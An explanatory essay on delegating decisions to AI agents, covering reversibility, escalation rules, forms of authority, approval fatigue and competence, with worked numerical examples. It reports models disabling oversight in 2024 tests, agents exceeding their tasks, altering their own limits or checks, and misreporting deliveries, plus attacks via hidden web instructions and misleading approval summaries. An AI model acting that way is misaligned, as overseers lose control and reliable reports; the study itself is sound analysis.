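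An agent can also depart from its instructions in order to help. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several degrees of help, which are easy to illustrate with an order for 500 bolts from Supplier A:

- **Literal help:** the agent orders the bolts from A.
- **Overhelp:** it also orders the nuts that the company will need.
- **Critical help:** it gets the same bolts from another supplier because A is running late.
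- **Hyper-critical help:** it orders nothing, because the company is about to discontinue the product that uses the bolts.

In the last case the agent serves an interest that the principal had not considered. Falcone and Castelfranchi think principals usually welcome this kind of initiative, but they describe how it causes conflict. The agent may upset a larger plan it knows nothing about, or misjudge the results. It may also lack the authority to change the task, even when it is right about the company's interests.

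One way to tell a decision about means from a decision about ends is to imagine showing the principal the outcome of each option. If the principal would accept either as fulfilling its instruction, the agent decided only about means. If the principal would say that one of them isn't what it meant, the agent decided about ends. The distinction therefore depends on the principal as well as the task, so an agent can't always draw it alone.

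The agent can often tell when the line matters, though. If a Supplier C offered the part for 7 dollars with a 1 percent failure rate, C would be cheapest under both meanings, and the agent could go ahead. Between A and B, the two meanings lead to different choices, so the agent has good reason to ask. This rule fails if the agent has thought of only one meaning.

### Reversibility, reach and who bears the harm

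A grant can also sort decisions by what happens when they go wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI models that build and test software, lists five properties of an action that limit how far anyone should automate it. It ranks reversibility as the most important because it "converts an error into a cost". If the company can cancel an order within a day for 50 dollars, a wrong order caught in time costs 50 dollars.

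*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action by reversibility and consequence. A profile lists the classes that are open to an agent and, separately, those that are closed to it. Some of the classes are:

| Class | Example | How hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully reversible |
| Write internally | Add case notes | Reversible |
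| Submit or commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partially reversible |

Whether an action is reversible depends on what the tool does and on how hard the action is to undo in practice, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out. It doesn't depend on who decides, so a manager's approval of a deletion doesn't make the file any easier to recover.

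Whether an action can be reversed depends on the system's surroundings. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats reversibility as a *recovery contract* that somebody declares for each action, and sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4. By default, its software asks for approval for R2 to R4 and leaves existing rules in force for R0 and R1. The software makes no backups, so a declared class can depend on backups that somebody else has to keep. If an administrator switches them off, deleting a file becomes irreversible even though the agent and its instructions haven't changed. If a grant of authority relies on reversibility, someone therefore needs to check that the means of recovery still exist.

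Some sellers allow purchases to be cancelled and others don't, so two sources can classify purchases differently and both be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists purchases as irreversible, along with sending emails and deleting files. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies trades within a cancellation window as partially reversible.

Even a fully reversible action can do lasting harm. A bank can lift a block on a card in seconds, but the customer may already have spent an evening stranded without money. Because the customer bears the harm, a measure of how easily the bank can recover will understate the stakes. *Can You Undo It?* therefore offers reversibility as a complement to judgments of severity, not a replacement for them. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lists actions that should wait for human approval, including permanently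 blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process and releasing sensitive information outside an organisation.

A decision's reach, or the number of people it affects, also matters. An agent that puts a wrong price in one quote misleads one customer, whereas the same error in a catalogue may mislead 10,000. Both are external communication, and the company can send a correction in either case.

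These considerations can conflict with urgency, another of the five properties in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Urgency is the time available for a decision relative to the time a competent person would need to review it. If a suspicious payment leaves in two seconds and a review takes two minutes, nobody can approve the decision beforehand, however serious its consequences. The bank must either let the system act first or not automate the decision.

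Someone also has to decide how fine the classes should be. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and impact, then blocks some, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a human. If the classes are too coarse, the gate holds up safe actions. Treating all email as one class, for instance, would put a routine receipt in the same queue as a letter ending a contract. Too many requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users click approve by reflex. Very fine classes avoid this but make the classifier hard to maintain.

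### Decisions about authority itself

Some decisions change who has the authority to make other decisions. The most advanced class in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* covers creating sub-agents and granting credentials to other agents. The paper calls such actions "amplifying" and doesn't grade how reversible they are. An agent that gives another agent the ability to place orders may enable many mistakes, rather than the one it would make by placing a bad order itself.

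An obvious rule is that an agent can hand on no more than it has. If G is the agent's grant and G′ the grant it gives a sub-agent, then

G′ ⊆ G

This stops a purchasing agent with a $5,000 limit from creating a sub-agent with a $10,000 limit, but it doesn't deal with combinations of agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns that several agents together can acquire capabilities that none of them holds, and calls for tests of the whole system. For example, if one agent may add suppliers to the approved list and another may order from any supplier on it, the two together can buy from any supplier, which neither could do alone.

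If a single agent holds both powers, it can change its own limits. It can permit any of the 40 offers that the company forbids and then make that offer. The list of permitted offers still has 80 entries, but the agent can now go beyond it without breaking a rule. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes a related security test, which checks whether an action touches the system's own training data, detection thresholds or verifier, since an error there can weaken the protection against later errors.

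Falcone and Castelfranchi allow agents to adjust their own autonomy in both directions. An agent that lacks the competence for a task may take on less than the principal delegated, and a helpful agent may take on more. Taking on less usually delays the principal's work, while taking on more can expose the principal to losses it did not agree to risk.

Escalation is the usual way of taking on less, and it too involves a decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule for it. An agent should escalate an action *a* if

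p < τ, or a ∈ I, or c(a) > B

where p is the probability that the action will succeed, τ is a confidence threshold, I is the set of irreversible actions, c(a) is the cost and B is the amount the agent may spend alone. Any one condition is enough. With a threshold of 0.9 and a limit of 5,000 dollars, an agent would go ahead with a reversible order for 3,000 dollars if it put the chance of success at 0.95, and would escalate the same order at 0.85.

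Ordinary software can check the cost and the list of irreversible actions. But if the agent supplies the probability, the rule leaves part of the decision with the system it is supposed to restrain, and an overconfident agent will escalate too little. The guide also counts purchases as irreversible, so an agent would have to escalate every purchase whatever it cost, and the spending limit would never make a difference. A company that wants the limit to work has to treat at least some purchases as reversible.

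Escalating can also settle a matter by default. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, if nobody answers a request in time, the system stops or holds the action, depending on the organisation's settings. If the agent escalates an offer that expires at five o'clock and the manager has gone home, the offer expires without anyone deciding to decline it.

The principal must also decide who checks the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the principal, the agent that did the work, a third agent, or nobody. If the purchasing agent both places orders and confirms deliveries, it can record a missing shipment as received and no one will know. Delegating the check therefore widens the agent's autonomy, even if the range of orders it may place stays the same.

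### The case against delegating final goals

A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. Many people who would let an AI system choose plans, or even sub-goals, think nobody should ever let it choose these. Adewumi and colleagues defend a position of this kind with twelve arguments, which range from extinction to job losses. Their argument about goals goes roughly as follows:

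1. A system that may choose its own goals could replace the ones people gave it.
2. Some of the new goals would be disastrous for people.
3. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the system will avoid those goals.
4. Responsible human oversight lowers the risk, and the benefits of doing without it do not outweigh that risk.
5. People should therefore never let a system choose its goals without such oversight.

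Some philosophers deny that an intelligent system would replace its final goal, because doing so would work against the goal it already has. An agent that cares only about low costs, for example, can foresee that it would spend more if it cared about something else. Adewumi and colleagues side with Wolfhart Totschnig, who answers that the ability to reconsider one's goals is a hallmark of intelligence. They also cite tests from 2024 in which AI models tried to disable oversight, but they say this happened when the experimenters strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal. This is evidence that models can use dangerous means to pursue a goal they were given, which supports limiting what a system may do to its own oversight more than it supports the claim that systems change their goals. Even if a system would never change its final goal, that is reassuring only if the goal is good.

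A Kantian reply accepts that a system might choose its goals but denies that the goals would be disastrous, because a truly autonomous agent must be ethical. Adewumi and colleagues respond that humans are autonomous and have waged wars for generations. A Kantian would probably reject this example, since on Kant's view a person who does wrong is not acting autonomously. A worse problem for the Kantian reply is that an engineer would have to establish that a machine was ethical before calling it autonomous, and whether the machine is ethical is the question in doubt.

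Other critics hope to make systems safe before anyone gives them such authority, either by designing them to be friendly to humans or by testing them thoroughly. Adewumi and colleagues answer that developers already try. They cite research in which training a model to be harmless partly conflicted with training it to be helpful, and they note that dangerous behaviour has appeared despite extensive tests. This is good evidence that no guarantee of safety exists now, but it doesn't show that none ever will, and people entrust each other with important choices without guarantees. Adewumi and colleagues nevertheless reject any time limit on their position, saying that some of their arguments have none. The most durable of these is probably that people lose some autonomy when machines choose for them, because this would be true even if the machines chose well.

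Defenders of full autonomy also argue that human involvement slows progress. Adewumi and colleagues reply that removing people would leave them redundant and without a sense of value. But they also argue that many users already accept AI decisions without evaluating them critically, which weakens their own case for oversight. If so, a human who nominally oversees a system's goals may approve whatever it proposes. They leave the form of oversight to developers in each field, so the oversight depends heavily on what "responsible" requires.

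Their conclusion is also narrower than a ban on delegating goals. They define a fully autonomous system as one that reaches Zeigler's third level *without* responsible human oversight, so their conclusion allows a system that proposes new goals and waits for a human to accept them. But their position also covers more than goals. They hold that autonomous weapons at the second level, which adapt to their surroundings but pursue goals that people set, are dangerous enough to threaten humanity if no one oversees them. The depth of a decision is therefore not the only reason to withhold it from a system, since a decision to kill is about means in most wars but is still irreversible.

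A separate argument doesn't depend on predictions about AI. If an agent picks final goals without regard to what its principal wants, it is hard to see how it still acts for the principal. A founder can let trustees choose which causes her foundation will support, and people still regard them as acting for her. But she has usually told them that the causes must be charitable, so she has delegated the choice of goals only within a purpose of her own. A company could give an AI agent the same kind of latitude and still set the final goals itself.

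### Which activities people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of which decisions people would let a system make. The survey, run between April and July 2026, covered 289 American adults with experience of AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The survey defined an AI agent as a program that acts "to achieve user-defined goals", so it did not cover the choice of final goals.

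For the main question, respondents rated how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

| Area | Mean | One of the five scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Adjusting heating and lighting |
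| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Finding ways to cope with stress |

Respondents chose "the entire amount" in 15.0 percent of all ratings and "none" in 16.0 percent. For mental health, they chose "none" in 31.8 percent. Opinions on personal finance were more divided than its average shows, with the second-highest share of "none" (18.7 percent) and the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17.0 percent).

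Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. After adjustment for the other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 points more delegation. People also delegated more if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Neither concern about privacy nor a task's effect on the well-being of people the respondent cared about made a measurable difference after adjustment. The second result is surprising if one expects people to decide what to delegate based on who could be harmed, but the adjustment may hide such an effect. If people trust AI less with tasks that could hurt their families, the estimate for trust will include that difference.

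Sorting tasks by area is also crude, since travel includes both booking a flight, which commits money, and writing a packing list, which commits nothing. Wheeler and colleagues did not compare individual tasks statistically on the main question, because each scenario received fewer than 60 ratings on average and they had not designed the scenarios to vary reversibility or other properties systematically. The respondents were rating scenarios with hypothetical agents, and 61.9 percent had a positive or very positive attitude to AI.

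Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement described in their own words how the system should work. Of the 2,156 answers that could be classified, 66.2 percent asked for help or collaboration, 48.0 percent asked the AI to perform the task itself and 25.6 percent asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI does much of the work and the human keeps authority over the decisions that matter. The evidence that people want to keep this authority is weaker than the evidence that they want collaboration, because only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision for a human, although some people may have taken that for granted.

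## Authority over a decision

Decision authority is the right to make a decision, either alone or subject to someone else's approval or veto. The survey respondent who wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming them was dividing this authority. Decision authority can change while the permitted options stay the same, as with the company's 5,000-dollar limit.

### Five forms of authority

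Suppose the purchasing agent finds a good offer for 3,000 dollars. The company can give it authority over the purchase in at least five forms:

| Form | What the agent does | If the manager does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advise | Recommends the offer | No order goes out |
| Act after approval | Prepares the order and places it once the manager approves | No order goes out |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the order and places it two hours later | The order goes out |
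| Act and report | Places the order, then tells the manager | The order stands |
| Act alone | Places the order and tells nobody | The order stands |

Advice leaves the manager more work than a request for approval does. If the agent only advises, she places the order herself and can change the quantity, whereas if it asks for approval, she only has to click "yes".

Approval and veto differ in what happens to a proposal the manager doesn't answer. Suppose the agent proposes 100 orders, and the manager has time to read 70 of them and objects to one in ten of those. If the agent needs her approval, 63 orders go out, she rejects 7, and the 30 she didn't read lapse, although she would have accepted about 27 of them. If she has only a veto, 93 orders go out, including about 3 that she would have stopped. The better arrangement depends on whether losing the 27 orders would cost the company more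 than placing the 3 bad ones.

An agent that acts and then reports has made the decision as fully as one that acts without reporting. The report helps a manager only if she can still cancel the action or uses the report to change what the agent may do next time.

### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

The best-known ordering of these forms comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control such vehicles remotely with varying amounts of automation. Their scale has ten levels, which Parasuraman and colleagues restated in 2000 roughly as follows:

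| Level | What the computer does | Form of authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advise |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advise |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advise |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Act after approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Act unless vetoed |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Act and report |
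| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Act and report, on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Act and report, at its discretion |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Act alone |

Levels 2 to 4 of the scale are ordered by how many options the computer shows, which is a poor guide to who decides. A manager who receives all 120 offers and has five minutes to choose will probably pick from the top of the list, so the agent's sorting largely determines her choice.

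Level 6 ranks above level 5 because the action goes ahead if the human doesn't respond. But a manager who has a week to veto an order may have more influence over it than a manager who has to approve 50 orders in a morning has over each of them.

At levels 7 through 9, the computer makes the decision, and the levels differ only in how it reports to people. A manager who asks for the log every evening at level 8 knows more than one who deletes the automatic reports at level 7. Reporting at level 9 can range from a report on every order to none at all.

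The scale's ten levels also omit arrangements in which the human proposes an action and the computer can veto it, as when accounting software blocks any payment over budget.

### Shares of control among several agents

The scale describes one human and one computer, but a decision may involve several of each. Barber and Martin define autonomy for such groups in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*. Since no agent is free of all outside intervention, the paper distinguishes three kinds of intervention. Other agents can change an agent's surroundings, as when a supplier withdraws an offer. They can influence its beliefs, as when a colleague reports that a supplier delivers late. They can also take part in determining its goals and tasks, as when a manager tells it to buy from Supplier A.

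Barber and Martin define an agent's degree of autonomy, with respect to a goal it actively pursues, as the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent. For them, only intervention in goals and tasks reduces autonomy in its main sense.

An agent can therefore have a different degree of autonomy for each of its goals. Barber and Martin use this to explain why people disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous. A thermostat autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range, but it doesn't choose the temperature, and people disagree about which of these goals matters more.

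In a group of agents, a *decision-making framework* specifies who makes decisions about a goal and who has to carry them out. Agents can belong to different frameworks for different goals, and some can change frameworks while they run. For example, two purchasing agents might choose suppliers jointly in normal weeks but let one decide for both during a shortage.

An agent's share of such a decision is hard to quantify. Suppose three agents decide by majority and have 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 votes. No decision can pass without the agent that has 50 votes, and either of the others can supply the one extra vote it needs. The agents with 49 votes and 1 vote therefore have the same power.

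The definition's main weakness is its treatment of beliefs. A competitor could determine every order the purchasing agent places by feeding it false prices, without assigning it a task, and by this definition the agent would be no less autonomous. Barber and Martin classify each intervention by its primary effect, but they acknowledge that it can be hard to tell which intervention caused a change inside an agent.

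### What went wrong with the office assistants

An agent may also have to hand over authority in the middle of a task. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this problem with a system that they and their colleagues used every day at the University of Southern California. Each user had a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a research presentation.

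The assistant's hardest decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user's judgment was usually better than the assistant's, but she might be slow to answer a message while her colleagues waited in the meeting room.

The first version of the assistant learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices, one for what to do and another for whether to ask first. When the rules required it to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which kept the people in the meeting room waiting. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself.

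This helped, but it also led to some failures. Tambe's assistant cancelled his meeting with the division director and later volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Pynadath's assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another assistant delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Scerri and colleagues give several reasons for these failures. Tambe's assistant had generalised too far from a few examples. The time limit returned decisions to the assistant even when it was likely to decide badly and a mistake would have serious consequences. The assistant that kept delaying the meeting applied a correct rule each time, but did not consider how much the repeated delays would inconvenience everyone else in total.

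### Strategies for transferring control

They solved this by having the assistant plan a sequence of transfers, which they call a *transfer-of-control strategy*. In their notation, H means the human has control and A means the agent does, so H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then decide". D stands for an action that allows more time for the decision, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. In the strategy ADH, the agent tries to decide, postpones the meeting if it can't, and then asks the human.

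The best strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the human will answer and how much waiting costs. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, the expected value of asking the human and taking control back at time T is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − F(T)] [Q_A − W(T)]

Q_H and Q_A are the expected values of the human's and the agent's decisions. W(t) is the cost of waiting until time t, p(t) is the probability density of the human answering at time t, and F(T) is the probability that she has answered by time T. The integral covers the cases in which she answers by time T, and the other term covers the rest.

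The researchers estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the assistant's is worth 1, each minute of waiting costs 0.2, and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes. The expected values are then:

| Strategy | User at workstation | User on handheld device |
| --- | --- | --- |
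| Assistant decides at once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ask, wait five minutes, then decide | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 9.0 | −2.0 |

The assistant should ask a user at her workstation and wait for an answer, but should make the decision itself when the user has only a handheld device. Users answer within five minutes 63 percent of the time in the first case and only 8 percent of the time in the second. An assistant that always used the same strategy would sometimes do badly, as Scerri and colleagues predicted for their office.

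The time limit is never the best option in this example, because each minute of waiting does the same harm. If it was worth waiting for the user at the start, it is still worth waiting later. A limit becomes useful when each minute does more harm than the last, as happens once people have gathered in a meeting room. Scerri and colleagues modelled harm that rose exponentially and concluded that most strategies for their office should end with the assistant in control.

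Postponing the meeting is most useful when the user is moderately likely to answer, because the extra time is wasted if she almost certainly won't answer and hardly needed if she will answer soon anyway. The best number of postponements depends on the case, partly because each one annoys the other participants more than the last.

The assistant found its best strategy with a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and rewards of the outcomes. Standard algorithms then compute the best action for every situation. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in factors such as the time, the user's location and whether she had answered. It gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, so the assistant would postpone a meeting at most three times.

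Between June and December 2000, ten people used the system heavily, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of these changes on their own. The system chose the presenter in five of seven auctions, and a human chose in the other two. Authority passed in both directions between the assistants and their users, but these numbers don't show whether the decisions were good. The users were also a research group that included the system's designers.

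### Letting users forbid or require actions

Some users wanted a say in when they kept control. A user may know, for instance, that she always answers when she is in her office, even if the designer's estimates say otherwise. Scerri and colleagues therefore let users add four kinds of constraint:

- **Forbidden action:** the assistant must never take a certain action in a certain situation, such as deciding alone while the user is in her office.
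- **Forbidden state:** it must never bring about a certain situation, such as a meeting at noon.
- **Required action:** it must at some point take a certain action in a certain situation.
- **Required state:** it must eventually bring about a certain situation.

These constraints are absolute, so a forbidden state must have probability exactly 0 and a required state probability 1. An assistant might accept a serious drawback in exchange for a large benefit, but it cannot trade away these constraints.

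If a user's constraints forbid every action in some situation, the assistant has to avoid any earlier action that might lead to that situation. A few simple prohibitions can therefore rule out much more than the user intended. A user can also require an outcome that no plan can guarantee, such as one that depends on a reply from a colleague who might not respond.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes authority by the role left to the user. Its running example is an agent that helps a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

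| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work | Reads reports, with search suggestions and summaries from the agent |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Analyses the data while the agent reads the literature |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences | Tells the agent which topics to explore further |
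| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off on important actions | Supplies a password and confirms the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and can switch the agent off | Receives the finished report |

The "operator" at level 1 is the user who drives the work, not the company that deploys the agent. The model and its tools are the same at every level, and only the user's involvement changes. At level 3, for example, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over the work or edit the results directly.

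The approver is only one step from the top here, whereas approval is in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The two are compatible because the scale applies to one decision, while the roles apply to a whole task. A level-4 agent asks for approval of a few actions and decides everything else itself. A company that knows an agent is at level 4 therefore knows little about the agent's authority over payments, unless it also knows whether payments need approval.

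Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who devised these levels, propose *autonomy certificates* to inform others how an agent will behave. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and surroundings. A third party, such as a government agency or nonprofit organisation, would issue it. The developer would submit the agent with an *autonomy case*, an argument backed by evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level, and the third party would run its own tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate after a change such as adding a tool that could alter a database.

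Certificates could also help people combine agents from different developers. A group of only level-1 agents would do nothing, since each would wait for instructions, and a group of level-5 agents could be hard to steer or audit.

They suggest determining an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, it is at level 5. If not, a user becomes more involved in each round until the agent reaches the required success rate, and the amount of involvement it needed determines its level.

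Poor performance could look like low autonomy on this test. An agent that never asks before acting and often makes mistakes would need a lot of help to reach the required success rate, so it could receive a low level even though it makes every decision itself.

### Who answers for a delegated decision

A user's role determines who decides, but not who has to answer for the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing a task into parts. Suppose the purchasing agent hires a shipping agent. The shipping agent is allowed to choose the carrier (authority), must get the goods to the warehouse (responsibility) and has to answer for them if they disappear (accountability).

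However, the three don't move in the same way. Suppose the shipping agent hires a customs agent, which fills in a form incorrectly. Tomašev and colleagues hold that an agent can't escape accountability by blaming a subcontractor. The purchasing agent would claim its loss from the shipping agent, which would then claim from the customs agent. Authority over the form has passed down the chain, but the shipping agent is still accountable for it. "Transfer" therefore describes authority better than accountability, because each new agent becomes accountable without relieving the one before it.

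In a long chain of agents, the person who made the original request can't reasonably check every one. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. Accepting liability means little for an agent with nothing to lose, so they also suggest that agents deposit money before starting work and forfeit it if they fail. A person or company has to supply that money and therefore bears the loss.

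People can also be held accountable for decisions they don't really control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting human experts into a chain just to take the blame, which is known as a *moral crumple zone*. An example would be an expert who has to sign off on 500 customs forms a day.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have described a similar gap inside companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it, and top executives often rubber-stamp proposals from their divisions.

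Information explains the difference. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent can each look into a set of possible projects. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite, which earns her B. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. This earns her αB on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far his interests match hers. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

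u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't, which has probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose the best offer for each order saves the company 100 dollars (B = 100), the purchasing agent is informed 90 percent of the time (e = 0.9), and α is 0.8. A manager who investigates one order in ten gets 74.80 dollars per order, before the cost of her time. Investigating every second order would raise this to 86 dollars. If the extra checking costs more than the 11.20 dollars per order it adds, she does better to approve most orders unread. With α at 0.95, the extra checking adds only 5.80 dollars. The manager has less reason to check an agent that serves the company well, so her authority over its decisions can become a formality.

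In the model, rubber-stamping is sensible because an uninformed principal who chose for herself might do worse. But this assumes that the agent's favourite project always brings the principal some benefit, and that an agent who knows nothing says so. Neither assumption is safe for AI agents. Instructions hidden in a web page could lead an agent to propose a payment that only harms the company, and the manager's formal authority to reject the payment gives no protection if she approves it unread. Tomašev and colleagues also note that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong.

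Aghion and Tirole also explain how a principal can lose control without meaning to. If she is responsible for too many decisions, she has little time to learn about each one. A manager with half an hour a day for approvals can give three minutes each to 10 requests, but only six seconds each to 300. Urgency has a similar effect. Directors who first see the annual report when it is due for approval usually have to accept it.

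A manager who approves everything can still start reading the requests tomorrow, or take the decision away from the agent altogether. But until she does, the agent's proposals determine what the company buys. Feng and colleagues argue a related point about safety tests, that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money on its own poses about the same risk as one that needs none.

### How carefully people review what agents propose

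Scerri and colleagues assumed that a user who answered her assistant would answer correctly. Research on AI agents gives reason to doubt this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports belong to both groups). For example, a prompt may show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script that could do anything. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often review works.

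*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three designs in an experiment. One let participants write rules in advance about what an agent could do, had to ask about or could never do. Under this design, the agents carried out 148 actions that exceeded their task. Participants had approved 133 of these (90 percent), and the other 15 had run automatically.

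Participants who wrote rules saw fewer prompts about such actions than those using the other designs, but they approved a larger share of them. Fewer prompts therefore don't guarantee more careful review. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Participants who had forbidden an action never saw a prompt for it, so those who did see one were probably more willing to approve it from the start.

Repeated approval requests probably weaken users' review further. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were in a hurry. These are self-reports, but people seldom have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness. Because users may approve requests without reviewing them, a long record of approvals is weak evidence that a user trusts an agent.

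Even an attentive person can't always judge an action from its description. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A manager who had to approve each of the ten 4,000-dollar valve orders might accept them all, because no single order would show that the total was 40,000 dollars. The paper also cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent then executes.

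Attackers could exploit these weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both develop agents, told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability.

Some remedies change what the human approves. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which a user approves a whole plan once instead of every step. This saves effort and can show her how the steps fit together, but she has no say over details the plan leaves open. Other systems let her edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. She can then correct the quantity of an order without rejecting it, but only if she reads the order closely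 enough to notice that the quantity is wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues would instead make some approvals harder to give. Routine actions would go through without interruption, but in unusual or uncertain cases the system would require the reviewer to justify her decision or step in herself. Having to write why an order is acceptable makes it harder to approve by reflex, though she could paste in the same sentence every time.

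A company can't tell from the approval rate whether its manager has real authority over the agent's purchases. If she approves 99 orders out of 100, she may have read them all and found only one bad one, or she may have read almost none. The company could test this by mixing 20 deliberately flawed orders in with the real ones and cancelling any she approved. If she stopped 18 of them, she would have a good deal of real authority. If she stopped only one, the company would be relying on an approval step that catches few bad orders.

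## Competence and its relation to permission

Competence is how reliably a system decides well on a given kind of decision under given conditions. The statement "the agent is competent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of decision, the conditions and the reliability that the principal requires. For example, a manager who stops 18 of 20 deliberately flawed orders can probably catch about nine in ten flawed orders of that kind, but her score doesn't show how she would do with 300 orders in a morning or whether she could negotiate a contract. Test results for the agent whose orders she reviews have the same limits.

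### Competent at what, and how often

Let k be a class of decisions, c a set of conditions and r the required reliability. A system is competent for k under c at reliability r if

P(decides well | k, c) ≥ r

Suppose the purchasing agent makes a good choice in 97 percent of routine reorders and 70 percent of first-time purchases. If the company requires 95 percent, the agent is competent for reorders but not for first-time purchases. If nine in ten orders are reorders, its overall rate is 94.3 percent, which differs from its rate for either class. If first-time purchases rise to half of all orders, the overall rate falls to 83.5 percent, although the agent hasn't changed.

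An agent's competence can differ widely between related tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents working without help inside the company succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35 percent of tasks that involved launching it, and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. A researcher who had only seen the agents monitor training might well let them launch it too, and they would then fail about two-thirds of the time.

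Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on the class of task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164.

High reliability also takes many decisions to establish. If an agent makes n decisions without an error, one can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing 99 percent reliability therefore takes about 300 decisions without an error, and showing 99.9 percent takes about 3,000. These decisions must all belong to the class in question and be made under the conditions in which the agent will work.

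### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

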